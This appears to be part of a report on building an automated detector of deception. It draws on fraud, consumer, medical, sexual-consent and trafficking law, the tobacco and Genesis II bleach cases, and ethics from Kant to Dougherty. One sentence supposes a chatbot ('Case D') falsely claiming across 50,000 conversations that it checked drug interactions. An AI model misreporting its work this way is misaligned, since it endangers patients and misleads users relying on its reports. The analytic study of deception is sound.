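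Under the United Kingdom's Fraud Act 2006, a deception does not have to succeed to be fraud. A person commits fraud under section 2 by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain, cause a loss or expose someone to a risk of loss. A scam email can therefore be fraud even if every recipient deletes it. A representation counts as false if it is wrong or misleading and the speaker knows that this is, or may be, so. It can be implied, and it can concern the speaker's own state of mind, so a builder who takes a deposit for work he never means to do has made a false representation. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, the Act replaced several older offences, including obtaining property by deception, which required the deception to succeed.

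The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, uses a test that does not depend on the seller's state of mind. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a deceptive representation, omission or practice must be material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC (2016) describes a point as material if it would likely affect consumers' conduct or decisions. The test covers false price claims, hazardous products sold without adequate warnings, and salespeople who misrepresent why they have made contact. The FTC does not have to prove that an advertisement injured or even misled anyone (Fair, 2019).

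These tests give different results for Case B, the man who sincerely sells bleach as a cancer cure. He has not committed fraud at common law or under the Fraud Act, provided he doesn't suspect that his claim might be untrue. His advertisement is still deceptive by the FTC's test, because buyers are likely to believe it and whether a medicine works is one of the most important facts about it. When an advertisement is aimed at a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the FTC considers how it would affect an ordinary member of that group. This matters because desperate patients may believe claims that other people would not.

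Whether the seller broke the law is separate from whether the sale stands. In English contract law, a false statement that induces someone to enter a contract generally makes the contract voidable, even if the person who made the statement believed it. A voidable contract binds both sides unless the misled party cancels it. A buyer's agreement can therefore be defective even when nobody was dishonest, so a detector meant to protect buyers need not require proof of intent.

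### Medicine

The leading British case on what doctors must tell patients is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes. When a diabetic woman gives birth vaginally, the baby's shoulders have a 9–10% risk of getting stuck. Montgomery's doctor did not mention this risk, partly because the doctor thought women told of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

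The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. The patient does not need to have held a false belief, so the rule protects a patient who has never wondered about a risk as well as one who wrongly thinks there is none. A definition of deception that requires a false belief would not cover the first patient.

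Montgomery won damages for negligence, but the court did not find that her doctor had treated her without consent. British courts generally accept a patient's consent as valid if she understood in broad terms what the doctor was going to do. A patient who was not warned of a risk usually has to show that a warning would have led her to choose differently and that she suffered an injury as a result. A detector can borrow the test for what patients should know, but it would be wrong to report every undisclosed risk as treatment without consent.

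### Sex

English judges have been much more reluctant to let deception invalidate consent to sex. Nineteenth-century courts allowed it in two situations, when a man impersonated a woman's husband and when he passed off sex as medical treatment. Section 76 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 builds on both. If a defendant intentionally deceived the complainant about the nature or purpose of the act, or intentionally induced consent by impersonating someone she knew personally, the court must conclude that she did not consent. Other deceptions fall under section 74, under which a person consents if he or she "agrees by choice, and has the freedom and capacity to make that choice".

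The wording of section 74 does not settle which other lies take away a person's choice. Judges have held that a man can negate a woman's consent by secretly not wearing a condom when she has insisted on one, or by making a promise to withdraw before ejaculation that he does not intend to keep. They have also held that deceiving a partner about one's gender can negate consent. But in 2018 the High Court upheld a decision not to prosecute an undercover police officer who had a relationship with an environmental activist. She believed that he shared her views, and said that she would not have consented if she had known who he was.

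The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Lawrance* (2020) shows how this line works. Jason Lawrance met a woman on a dating website. When she mentioned that a previous partner had had "the snip", he answered "so have I". At her home she asked him to confirm this, explaining that she did not want to risk pregnancy, and he assured her that he had had a vasectomy. They had sex twice without contraception. The next morning he messaged her to admit that he was still fertile. She became pregnant and had a termination.

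A jury convicted him on two counts of rape. The Court of Appeal accepted that the woman had relied on his lie and would otherwise have refused unprotected sex, but it quashed both convictions. In its view, a lie defeats consent only if it is closely connected to the performance of the sexual act, rather than to the broad circumstances surrounding it. It is not enough that the person would have refused had she known the truth. The woman had set no physical limits on the act. She had agreed to penetration and ejaculation without a condom, and the lie concerned only the risks and consequences.

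The judges worried about where a wider rule would lead. People lie to prospective partners about marriage, politics, religion, jobs and money, and such lies are often decisive. A bigamist does not commit rape under English law, and neither does a client who never intends to pay a sex worker. The judges thought any extension of the law called for public debate. They also declined to treat an outright lie differently from a failure to disclose, because deception ranges from short, clear lies to evasion and conduct that creates a false impression without words.

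These are good reasons for caution, but they do not justify the line the court drew. In *Rape, consent and a lie about fertility*, Krebs (2020) objects that the outcome can depend on whether a contraceptive method keeps out ejaculate or only sperm. A woman who insists on a condom and one who insists on a vasectomy may both want only to avoid pregnancy. The trial judge had called the distinction between the act and its consequences "artificial".

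Canadian courts give more weight to the danger. In *R v Cuerrier* (1998), a man who knew he had HIV had unprotected sex with two women without telling them. The Supreme Court of Canada held that dishonesty, including non-disclosure, can invalidate consent if it exposes the other person to a significant risk of serious bodily harm. Neither woman had tested positive for HIV by the time of the trial, so the risk was enough. One judge, Claire L'Heureux-Dubé, would have included any dishonesty that induced the consent. *R v Mabior* (2012) made the rule for HIV more precise by requiring a realistic possibility of transmission, which does not exist if the person has a low viral load and uses a condom.

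In *R v Hutchinson* (2014), a man pierced his condoms so that his partner would become pregnant, and she did. The majority of the Supreme Court held that she had agreed to the sexual activity but that his fraud invalidated her agreement, because taking away her choice about pregnancy was as serious as exposing her to a significant risk of bodily harm. On that reasoning, Lawrance's lie would probably have invalidated consent in Canada. The court added in *R v Kirkpatrick* (2022) that a person who insists on a condom has not agreed to sex without one, so the prosecution does not have to prove fraud in that situation.

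### Whether any deal-breaker is enough

Dougherty argues that ordinary opinion, like the law, is too lenient about sexual deception. He calls a feature of a sexual encounter a deal-breaker if it makes the other person unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. Since each partner is part of the encounter, a deal-breaker may be a partner's job, religion or feelings. His argument has two premises:

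1. It is seriously wrong to have sex with someone without her morally valid consent.
2. A person who has been deceived about a deal-breaker has not given morally valid consent.

Dougherty's argument has two premises. The first is that sex without valid consent is seriously wrong, and the second is that someone deceived into sex has not validly consented. If both are true, it is seriously wrong to deceive someone into sex, even with an everyday lie about a career. To support the first premise, Dougherty points out that sex with an unwilling comatose patient is seriously wrong even if the patient suffers no injury and never finds out. He concludes that the lack of consent explains the wrong better than harm does.

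The second premise is more controversial, and Dougherty gives three arguments for it. One concerns Victoria, a hippie, who makes clear that she wants to sleep only with someone who loves nature and peace. Chloe, a soldier who likes animals "only to eat or to hunt", pretends to be an animal-lover who did humanitarian work in a war zone. Anyone who says Victoria consented must explain why a partner's identity is a core feature of sex but a partner's job as a soldier is not. Dougherty thinks this distinction depends on a moralistic view of which reasons for refusing sex are good ones, and that the choice should be Victoria's.

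Another argument uses an example that does not involve sex. A man who loathes Chihuahuas lends Aisha his key because she says that her dog is a Great Dane. He comes home and finds a Chihuahua. He agreed to let in a Great Dane, so Aisha cannot defend herself by saying that he agreed to let in her dog. Dougherty argues that she would lack his consent even if she did not know about his dislike and lied only in case he might object.

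His third argument is that people waive only the rights they intend to waive, and that their intentions have unspoken limits. Someone who agrees to let a dog visit does not intend to admit one with rabies, even if he never considered the possibility. Suppose Courtney agrees to store Candace's antique skis, and neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. The argument awkwardly implies that Courtney has not validly consented if she would have refused had she known. Dougherty accepts this, but adds that Candace is blameless because she could not have been expected to know.

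Manson (2017), in *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, objects that deal-breakers vary in strength. In one case, a woman prefers not to sleep with older men, and a man dyes his hair to look younger. She would have turned him down if she had known his age, but she might easily have changed her mind, since she finds him witty and attractive. In another case, a man lies about his faith to a devout woman who would rather die than have sex outside her religion. Manson suggests that deception may invalidate consent only if it distorts the decision badly enough, just as only some kinds of pressure amount to coercion. He admits that it is hard to say how strong a deal-breaker must be, and he does not claim to have shown that this account of consent is adequate.

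Manson also thinks Dougherty confuses consent given to a particular person with consent given to anyone of a certain type. A patient who agrees to surgery permits any qualified surgeon to operate, so an unqualified person who does so acts without her consent. But someone who agrees to sex with a man she believes went to Harvard has consented to sex with him, not with Harvard graduates in general. Manson compares this to a woman who leaves a parcel of clothes for Bob, a scruffy neighbour, because she thinks he is homeless. Bob, who is in fact a well-paid professor, is puzzled but takes the clothes, and Manson says he does her no wrong.

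The example shows that a false assumption does not always cancel consent, but Bob did not deceive anyone. If he had dressed in rags to get the clothes, it would be much less clear that he had her permission. The point about strength is more damaging to Dougherty because it explains why people object more to some decisive lies than to others without ranking the lies by topic, so it does not rely on the moralism he criticises. *Consent and Deception* (Jubb, 2017) also defends the lenient view, arguing that deception need not seriously undermine consent and that some sexual deceptions may be seriously wrong for other reasons.

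Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021) argue instead, in *Not What I Agreed To*, that the deceived person gave valid consent, but to something other than the sex that took place. What she agreed to depends partly on the conventions that give words their meaning. This would explain why secretly removing a condom makes sex nonconsensual while a white lie does not, and it relies on conventions, which are more public than a person's private reasons.

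Rubenfeld agrees with Dougherty that fraud generally invalidates consent. A swindler who runs a Ponzi scheme commits theft, and a man who touches a woman while posing as a doctor commits battery. Rubenfeld argues that if rape were simply sex without consent, all sex obtained by deception would be rape. He rejects that conclusion and therefore the definition. He sees rape as a violation of self-possession, meaning physical control of one's own body. On this view, rape resembles slavery and torture, and it requires force. Rubenfeld counts drugging, tying up and threats as force, but not lies.

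In his reply, *No Way Around Consent* (2013), Dougherty argues that Rubenfeld's new definition still depends on consent. Suppose Jones lets Smith tie her up during sex only because he has falsely told her that he went to Yale. She has given up physical control, and the lie has invalidated her agreement to do so. On Rubenfeld's account, the encounter would become rape when Smith ties the knot, which is an odd place to draw the line. Dougherty also describes two real cases in which the victims kept physical control of their bodies, so a definition of rape that requires force would not cover them. Daniel Boro persuaded women that they had a fatal blood disease and that sex with him would cure it. Raymond Mitchell telephoned women, posing as their partners, and persuaded them to wait for him blindfolded.

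Rubenfeld gives two counterexamples to the broad rule that deception about a deal-breaker makes sex rape. Under that rule, a man who rapes only models could claim that his victim had raped him by pretending to be a model, and make-up and hair dye would become suspect. Dougherty answers the first by saying that the victim did not impose sex on her attacker. He accepts the point about everyday deception such as make-up and holds that such deception is a serious wrong whenever it is material to consent, though he would prefer to call the offence something other than rape. Brennan-Marquez (2013) objects that Rubenfeld gives no independent reason to prefer self-possession to autonomy when both lead to uncomfortable results.

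Their dispute is mostly about what to call a crime and how severely to punish it, so it does not help a detector decide whether someone consented. Manson's objection is relevant because he denies that every decisive lie invalidates consent.

### Work, and the recruiter

These disagreements matter little in Case A, where a recruiter offers an office job abroad that is really forced labour. The main international agreement on human trafficking, the United Nations' Palermo Protocol of 2000, defines trafficking by an act, a means and a purpose. The act may be recruiting, moving or harbouring someone. The means may be force, coercion, fraud, deception or the abuse of a position of vulnerability, among others. The purpose is exploitation, which includes forced labour, sexual exploitation and the removal of organs. If the trafficker used any of these means, the victim's consent to the intended exploitation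 is irrelevant. Recruiting, moving or harbouring anyone under 18 for exploitation is trafficking even without such means.

The worker's agreement in Case A is invalid under every approach. She agreed to do office work and to travel abroad for it because she believed the recruiter's claim that the job existed. The evaluator does not need to know her preferences to conclude that she would have refused forced labour. Forced labour is such a strong deal-breaker that Manson's test gives the same answer as Dougherty's. Her false belief also concerns the very thing she agreed to, as in the pink dye case.

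Small changes to the facts can make the case harder. If the office job is real but pays a tenth less than promised, the lie may allow the worker to cancel her contract, but it is not trafficking. If she agrees to do sex work but the recruiter hides that she will not be free to leave, the Protocol still applies. If the recruiter believes the job is real and is passing on someone else's false advertisement, he is not a trafficker because he lacks the purpose of exploiting her, but her consent is no more valid than if he had lied.

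The Protocol does not require the exploitation to have taken place. This suits a detector that has to act before the worker boards a plane, but the detector must still infer the recruiter's purpose from what he says and does.

| Field | Required mental state | Relevant facts | Is harm needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-law fraud | Knowing that the statement is false or not caring, and intending reliance | A material false statement on which the victim justifiably relied | Yes, a loss |
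| Fraud Act 2006, section 2 | Dishonesty, knowing that the statement is or might be false, and intending a gain, a loss or a risk of loss | Any false representation, express or implied | No |
| FTC deception test | None | A claim, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point | No |
| Sex, England | Intentional deception under section 76; otherwise, no reasonable belief in consent | The nature or purpose of the act, impersonation, or facts closely connected to its performance | No |
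| Sex, Canada (fraud) | Dishonesty, which may consist of non-disclosure | Facts that create the danger, such as HIV status or a damaged condom | A significant risk of serious bodily harm, or an equally serious deprivation |
| Medicine (*Montgomery*) | None beyond a failure to take reasonable care | Material risks and reasonable alternatives | Yes, an injury |
| Trafficking | The purpose of exploiting the person | Deception used to recruit, move or harbour an adult | No |

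### Tests that a machine could apply

Dougherty's standard is the hardest for a machine to apply because it depends on each person's reasons. He acknowledges that another person's deal-breakers are hard to know and that people may be unsure of their own. He also cites a dating website's report that its users claimed to be two inches taller, and to earn $20,000 more a year, than one would expect. Any of these exaggerations could be somebody's deal-breaker. A detector that flagged them all would flag a large share of the site's users, and it usually could not determine whether the lie had made a difference. Manson's version is even harder to automate, since the machine would have to estimate how close the person was to changing her mind.

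Deal-breakers are sometimes visible in a transcript. A person may state a condition, as Victoria did, or ask a direct question just before agreeing. The other party may show that he knows what would put her off. A lie about something is weaker evidence that it mattered to her, because people lie for many reasons, including to avoid an awkward conversation. A transcript may contain little of this evidence. In Lawrance's case, the couple's exchanges before they met included his claim to have had a vasectomy, but no sign that it was false. They also didn't show that the woman's consent depended on it, because she made that clear in person.

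The English and Canadian tests for sexual consent also depend on facts that a transcript rarely includes, such as what happened physically or how likely an infection was. The Fraud Act has the advantage of applying before anyone has lost money, but a machine would have to judge dishonesty from text. The FTC's test is the easiest to automate. It requires the content of the message, something to check it against, and a judgment about how a reasonable person would probably respond. However, it was designed for commerce and identifies unlawful advertisements rather than void agreements, so a positive result casts doubt on consent but does not prove it invalid.

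*Montgomery* supplies a good way of deciding what is material. A detector can assume that people care about what a reasonable person in their position would care about, and add anything that this particular person has said matters to her. The judge models that Fogliato and colleagues compared often disagreed about which transcripts were bad enough to fail, so it would be unwise to ask a model what is reasonable without further guidance. A rubric could instead list the facts that count for each kind of agreement:

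- For a job, the employer's identity, the work, the pay, and whether the worker can leave.
- For a payment, what the buyer will receive, who gets the money, and any condition that makes it hard to recover.
- For a medical procedure, what the practitioner will do, whether he or she is qualified, the serious risks, and the reasonable alternatives.
- For sex, the nature of the act, the partner's identity, and any condition that the person has set, such as the use of a condom.

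The last item covers more than English criminal law does. It would include Lawrance's lie and Chloe's, if the system had access to both the condition and the evidence that the answer was false. This breadth is defensible if the system responds by warning the person who is about to agree, since the decision remains hers, but it would not justify reporting Chloe for rape.

This kind of rubric will miss people with unusual deal-breakers that they never mention. Dougherty allows that a man who will sleep only with people born under Pisces may be responsible for saying so. That answer is harder to accept for someone who keeps quiet because she is embarrassed or afraid, and a system that relies on what people say will protect her less well than it protects others.

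## Deciding whether deception endangers life

Whether a lie invalidates a person's consent depends partly on what she cares about. Physical danger depends less on this, since bleach, for example, burns people regardless of their preferences. An evaluator looking for danger to life therefore needs to know less about the listener's preferences and more about poisons, machines and diseases.

The philosopher Sissela Bok called deceit and violence "the two forms of deliberate assault on human beings" (quoted in Lee's *Bok*, a page of university lecture notes). She argued that both can make people act against their will, and that deceit can do most of the harm that violence can. A poisoner, for example, can kill a victim by force or by labeling the poison "medicine". WWURA's *Lying*, a university association's review of her book, reports her explanation that a lie deprives people of the knowledge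 they need to choose and act.

Unlike a blow, however, a false belief injures people only if someone acts on it or fails to take a precaution, so the evaluator has to work out what a believer would probably do. Bok's comparison also covers only deliberate assaults, so it leaves out the sincere bleach seller in Case B.

### Three routes to injury

Deception can threaten life in three ways, and each calls for different evidence:

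- The victim acts on a false belief, as when the buyer in Case B drinks bleach. The evaluator needs to know what the message invites people to do and what happens to those who do it.
- Someone conceals a danger, and the victim carries on as before. A landlord might tell his tenants that a gas heater has passed its inspection when it is leaking carbon monoxide. His message doesn't ask them to do anything, so the evaluator needs evidence that the danger exists and that the tenants would otherwise have avoided it.
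- A deceived person harms someone else. A hoaxer might tell armed police that a gunman is holding hostages in a family's home. The family never sees the message, so an evaluator who considered only the danger to its recipients would miss the danger to them.

The last route also limits what consent can excuse. An adult who understands the risk of drinking bleach may accept that risk for herself, but she cannot accept it for a child to whom she gives bleach.

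### Grading the danger

An evaluator can grade a danger by asking five questions:

1. Severity: what is the worst injury that is reasonably likely?
2. Probability: how likely is that injury for a person who does what the message invites, or who stays exposed to the danger it conceals?
3. Reach: how many people will the message affect, including those who receive it second-hand?
4. Reversibility: can anyone undo the injury, or correct the false belief before it does damage?
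5. Time: how long is left before the injury, and what could someone do in that time?

Scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and adding up the scores can wrongly rank a mild harm above a probable death. Suppose a falsely advertised skin cream gives millions of people a mild rash within a day. It might score 1 for severity, 5 for probability, 5 for reach, 1 for irreversibility and 5 for urgency, a total of 17. A mechanic's lie about the brakes on one car might score 5, 3, 1, 5 and 2 on the same questions, a total of only 16.

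Severity works better as a threshold, so that only death and grave bodily injury count. Probability and reach then give the expected number of injuries, while reversibility and time determine how urgent the case is. Reach is easy to underestimate with chatbots. If the program in Case D falsely claims in 50,000 conversations that it checked for drug interactions, an evaluator who reads only one of them will record a reach of one.

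### An invented estimate

Suppose a video claims that a cleaning product cures a common illness, and 1,000,000 people watch it. If 2% believe it, that makes 20,000 believers. If 5% of them drink the product, 1,000 people do so, and if 1% of those are gravely injured, the video causes 10 grave injuries:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 10

The percentages are invented, and in practice an evaluator would often have to guess them. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor. If 20% of viewers believe the video instead of 2%, the estimate rises to 100 injuries, and if only 0.2% do, it falls to 1. The same applies to the share of believers who drink the product and the share of drinkers who are injured. If all three percentages were ten times too low, the true figure would be 10,000 injuries, and if all three were ten times too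 high, it would be 0.01.

Such errors do not simply cancel out. Suppose the evaluator thinks the injury rate among drinkers is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. These rates give estimates of 1 and 100 injuries, which average about 50, five times the original figure. Uncertainty about a danger can therefore be a reason to take it more seriously.

The total also doesn't define a "serious risk". If ten of a million viewers are injured, the risk is 1 in 100,000 per viewer but 1 in 100 per person who drinks the product. The second figure is the better test of whether the deception endangers life, because a liar could lower the first by showing the message to more people who will ignore it.

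The risk also depends on the audience. Suppose someone posts the same claim in a forum for 200 people with advanced cancer, where 20% believe it, 25% of believers act on it, and 10% of those who act are gravely injured. The expected number of injuries is 1, but the risk per reader is 500 times higher than for the video. Neither calculation includes people who stop an effective treatment because they think they have found a cure, which may be the greater danger for a cancer patient.

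### The tobacco companies

In 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organisations under a law against running an enterprise through a pattern of crime. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury for nine months, and in 2006 she found that the defendants had schemed to defraud smokers. *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*, a later opinion by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in the same case, summarises her findings. The companies knew by January 1964 at the latest that scientists agreed that smoking caused lung cancer and other diseases, but they kept denying it in public.

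The D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), which upheld most of the judgment, describes evidence that the presidents of five companies met in 1953 to plan a response to public concern about smoking. In January 1954 the manufacturers took out full-page newspaper advertisements that presented the link with lung cancer as unproven and called for more research. They maintained this "open question" position for more than forty years. A vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, a trade organisation, admitted in a letter to its president that a court might find their basic position false or misleading.

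The deception worked by all three routes. Smokers who believed the denials bought cigarettes, and the companies concealed the danger of continuing. They also promoted "light" cigarettes, especially to people thinking of quitting, as less harmful, although they knew that smokers compensate for lower nicotine by inhaling more deeply or covering the ventilation holes. Smokers do this largely without noticing, so they could not easily learn the truth from experience. The companies also denied that second-hand smoke caused disease, which gave smokers who believed them less reason to protect the people around them.

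Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections stating that smoking kills 1,200 Americans a day (about 438,000 a year) and that second-hand smoke kills more than 3,000 a year. Some of the smokers who died would have smoked even if the companies had told the truth. But if deception caused only one in a hundred of the smokers' deaths, it would still have killed more than 4,000 people a year.

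The companies argued that their statements could not be material because everyone already knew that smoking was dangerous. The D.C. Circuit replied that a statement is material if a reasonable person would consider its subject important, even if she does not believe the statement. This rule makes sense for fraud, because a swindler should not escape liability just because his victims were well informed. It does not work for estimating harm, because a lie does no harm if nobody believes it.

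Tobacco also shows that measuring only the time until injury can be misleading. A new smoker may not fall ill for decades, so a detector that dealt with the most urgent cases first would always put other cases ahead of his. But the court found that the companies designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction, and it is much easier to correct a false belief before a smoker becomes addicted than afterwards. Years of appeals also delayed the corrections ordered in 2006, which did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

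A detector would probably have had trouble with the 1954 tobacco advertisement, because a call for more research is not false in itself. From 1964, an evaluator could have compared the denials with published science. The danger to smokers was evident without the internal documents that the government needed to prove what executives knew.

### The Genesis II Church

Jonathan, Jordan, Joseph and Mark Grenon sold Miracle Mineral Solution through the Genesis II Church of Health and Healing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leaders of "Genesis II Church of Health and Healing"*, the solution contained sodium chlorite and water, which became a powerful industrial bleach when people drank it. The Grenons marketed it as a cure for cancer, Alzheimer's disease, HIV and, later, COVID-19. Mark Grenon, who co-founded the church, acknowledged that it had "nothing to do with religion" and that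 he had set it up to legalise the product and avoid jail.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had warned that the product could cause severe vomiting and life-threatening low blood pressure. It received reports of people being hospitalised, and some dying, after drinking it. These warnings would have made the deception easy for a detector to recognise, but it was harder to stop, as the Grenons kept distributing the product after courts ordered them to cease. Prosecutors announced charges in July 2020 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Father and Sons Charged in Miami Federal Court with Selling Toxic Bleach*, 2020), and a jury convicted all four men three years later. Jonathan and Jordan were sentenced to 151 months, partly for contempt of court, and the other two to 60 months.

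Sales records make the harm easier to estimate than in the video example. The Grenons sold tens of thousands of bottles, so an evaluator does not have to guess how many people saw and believed the claims. The rate of injury remains uncertain, because some customers may have bought several bottles and some injuries may have gone unreported. Suppose 20,000 people drank the product. An injury rate of 1% would mean 200 grave injuries and a rate of 0.1% would mean 20, and the danger is serious in either case.

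The jury found the Grenons guilty of conspiring to defraud *the United States* by distributing an unapproved and misbranded drug. A jury can reach that verdict without deciding whether the sellers believed in their cure. The convictions therefore do not show whether the Grenons were lying to customers or were as sincere as the seller in Case B, but the bleach was equally dangerous either way.

| | Tobacco companies | Genesis II |
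|---|---|---|
| Severity | Death from cancer, heart disease and other illnesses | Life-threatening low blood pressure, and death |
| Probability | High enough for smoking to kill 1,200 Americans a day | Uncertain, but the FDA received reports of deaths |
| Reach | The whole country, for more than forty years | Tens of thousands of bottles |
| Reversibility | Poor once a smoker is addicted | Good until the buyer drinks, then doubtful |
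| Time | Years before illness, but less before addiction | From the order to the first dose |

Tobacco did far more damage in total, but a buyer waiting for a bottle of bleach needed help sooner. A single score would hide this difference, which is one reason to record the five grades separately.

### A crime that leaves out Case B

British law has an offence that looks as if it should cover dangerous falsehoods online. Under section 179 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which came into force in January 2024 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits an offence if:

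1. he sends a message;
2. the message conveys information that he knows to be false;
3. he intends it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience;
4. he has no reasonable excuse for sending it.

A "likely audience" includes anyone who will foreseeably see the message, even after someone else forwards it. The harm does not have to occur. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Communications Offences*, a guide for prosecutors, notes that the Act does not define "non-trivial" and tells them to identify evidence of what harm the sender intended and why that harm was more than trivial.

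The seller in Case B fails to meet two of these conditions because he believes his claim and wants to cure his customers. A less innocent seller might not commit the offence either. If he suspects that bleach doesn't work but avoids finding out, he still doesn't *know* that his claim is false. This offence requires more than fraud did in the tobacco case, where the D.C. Circuit accepted reckless disregard for the truth. If he knows that the cure is useless but thinks it harmless and only wants the money, he meets the condition about knowledge but not the one about intending harm. Prosecutors could charge him under the Fraud Act instead.

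The Act treats forwarding a message as sending it, but a customer who shares the seller's post in good faith also commits no offence. Recognised news publishers cannot commit the offence, and a platform does not count as the sender of its users' messages.

Section 179 also covers cases that don't involve danger to life. Someone who falsely tells a mother that her son has died, meaning to cause her serious distress, could be guilty. A detector that copied the offence would therefore flag this message, even though it would miss the bleach case.

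The narrowness is justified because a conviction can send someone to prison, and an honest mistake about medicine does not deserve that. *The OSB and the Part 10 Comms Offences*, an analysis of the bill that became the Act, says that the new offence raises the threshold of criminality. One of the offences it replaced, in the Communications Act 2003, required only a purpose such as causing annoyance or needless anxiety. The Crown Prosecution Service nevertheless describes the new offence as much wider than its predecessors. Both descriptions can be true because Parliament required more serious intended harm but also defined "sending" very broadly.

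It is better to leave knowledge and intention out of the test for danger and record them separately, because they affect how the system should respond.

### Lies that protect life

Some deception saves lives. The standard example is lying to a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is hiding. According to the Kant Lexicon entry *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*, Immanuel Kant's 1797 essay of that name was a reply to the writer Benjamin Constant, who had attacked the principle that lying is always wrong. Kant maintained that it would be wrong to lie even to the murderer.

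The philosopher Jens Timmermann calls truthfulness Kant's "go-to duty" and notes that Kant justifies it differently in different works. In the 1797 essay, Kant argues that a right to lie would threaten the possibility of contracts and so wrong humanity in general. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) interprets this argument as philosophy of law and considers it "woefully inadequate". This criticism seems right, since people have gone on making contracts for centuries while believing that they may lie to murderers.

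Kant thought that a liar shares the blame for what follows. In one of his examples, a servant obeys an order to say that his master is not at home. The master slips out and commits a crime that the watchman sent to arrest him would have prevented. The example shows that a lie can have consequences its teller did not foresee. But so can the truth, and anyone can foresee the result of telling a murderer where his intended victim is.

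Christine Korsgaard argues on Kantian grounds that the lie is permissible. Kant's best-known test asks whether a principle could still serve its purpose if everyone followed it. A false promise to repay a loan fails, because nobody would lend money if everyone made such promises. Korsgaard argues that lying to the murderer passes if he conceals his purpose. He assumes that the person at the door doesn't know it, so he would expect a truthful answer even if everyone lied to murderers. She also holds that Kant's stricter requirement to respect other people as rational beings does not apply in the same way to someone resisting evil. *Lying, Deception and Kant*, which sets out her argument, objects that she misunderstands how Kant's test works. Another problem is that the test would not permit lying to a murderer who announced his purpose, because he would expect a lie.

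If deceit is a form of assault, as Bok's comparison suggests, the rules of self-defence can apply to it and give a simpler answer. Someone who may use force to stop a murderer may surely lie to him, since the lie does not injure him. As with force used in self-defence, the lie must be necessary and must not endanger a bystander.

The definition of life-endangering deception already leaves out the lie at the door, which reduces the danger. A detector still needs an explicit exception, because it could do harm through its mildest response. If it warned the murderer that the answer he had received was probably false, it would tell him to search the house. The system should therefore not alert the listener when all of these conditions hold:

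- there is evidence that he would use the truth to kill or gravely injure someone unlawfully;
- the falsehood withholds information that he would need to do so;
- believing it would not put anyone else in comparable danger, as sending him to a neighbour's house would.

The first condition is the hardest to check. A worker at a women's refuge who tells a caller that a resident isn't there may have no proof that the caller is violent, and the system may have only the refuge's records, which contradict her. Exempting false denials about a person's whereabouts by default would be safer, except when someone needs the truth to rescue that person, as when a kidnapper tells the police that his victim isn't there. Exempting only lies told to private individuals would catch the kidnapper's lie, but it would also expose people hiding from the police of a murderous government.

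The exception should not cover deceiving people about the risks they face, even for their own good, so it should not excuse silence like that of Nadine Montgomery's doctor. An official who exaggerates a storm to make people evacuate may save lives that day, but residents who discover the exaggeration may stay home when the next warning is accurate.

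## Separating deception from persuasion and protected speech

Health warnings, charity appeals, election speeches and advertisements all try to change what people believe or do, and many of them use fear, flattery or one-sided evidence. A detector that treated these devices as signs of deception would flag a great deal of honest speech, including some that saves lives. Before it considers consent or danger, it should therefore ask:

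1. Does the message make a claim of fact, or will its audience take it as fiction, satire, opinion or sales exaggeration?
2. If it makes a claim of fact, is the fact settled, or do informed people dispute it?
3. If everything in the message is true, does the selection of facts leave a false impression?
4. Does the appeal bypass or impair the audience's reasoning?

The order is roughly from easy to hard. A system can often recognise a joke from the message and its setting, but it needs information about the audience to judge whether an appeal impairs their reasoning.

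### Fact, fiction and sales talk

A novelist whose hero cures himself with bleach is not claiming that bleach cures cancer. Sales exaggeration such as "the best coffee in town," which lawyers call puffery, is usually too vague for anyone to check or rely on. The FTC judges a claim by how a reasonable consumer would read it, and that consumer would take "This coffee lowers your blood pressure" as a claim of fact.

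Opinions are harder to judge because they can imply facts. A pharmacist who says "I think this is safe for you" implies that she knows of no serious reason to doubt it. If she knows that the manufacturer has recalled the drug, her opinion conveys something false. An evaluator should look for the facts that an opinion implies, since a speaker can add "I think" to any claim.

Whether satire deceives depends on who sees it and where. A spoof article that recommends drinking bleach is harmless on a well-known comedy site, but if someone copies it into a forum for cancer patients without the site's name, readers there have no sign that it is a joke. The detector should judge each posting by how its likely readers will take it, and may have to warn readers about the copy while leaving the original alone.

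### Settled and disputed facts

The evaluator can compare a claim with the reference basis when the fact is settled. If informed people disagree, it should not pick a side, but it can still check what the speaker says about the evidence. Suppose three small trials of a drug gave conflicting results. A doctor who says she expects the drug to work is taking a position in the dispute, but a seller who says trials have proved it works is misreporting the trials, even if the drug does work.

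People who benefit from doubt can make a settled fact look disputed, as the cigarette companies did for more than forty years. The evaluator therefore has to judge the quality of the evidence, not how many people object. It can also make the opposite mistake, because its reference basis may present an official position as settled when the evidence for it is weak. This mistake is easier to find if the basis records the grounds for each fact and when somebody last checked it.

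### Selections of true facts

All advocates select facts. A lawyer's closing speech leaves out most of what helps the other side, but jurors expect this and also hear from the opposing lawyer. To test whether an omission is misleading, the evaluator can ask whether adding the missing fact would change the audience's conclusion, and whether that change would matter to a decision they are about to make.

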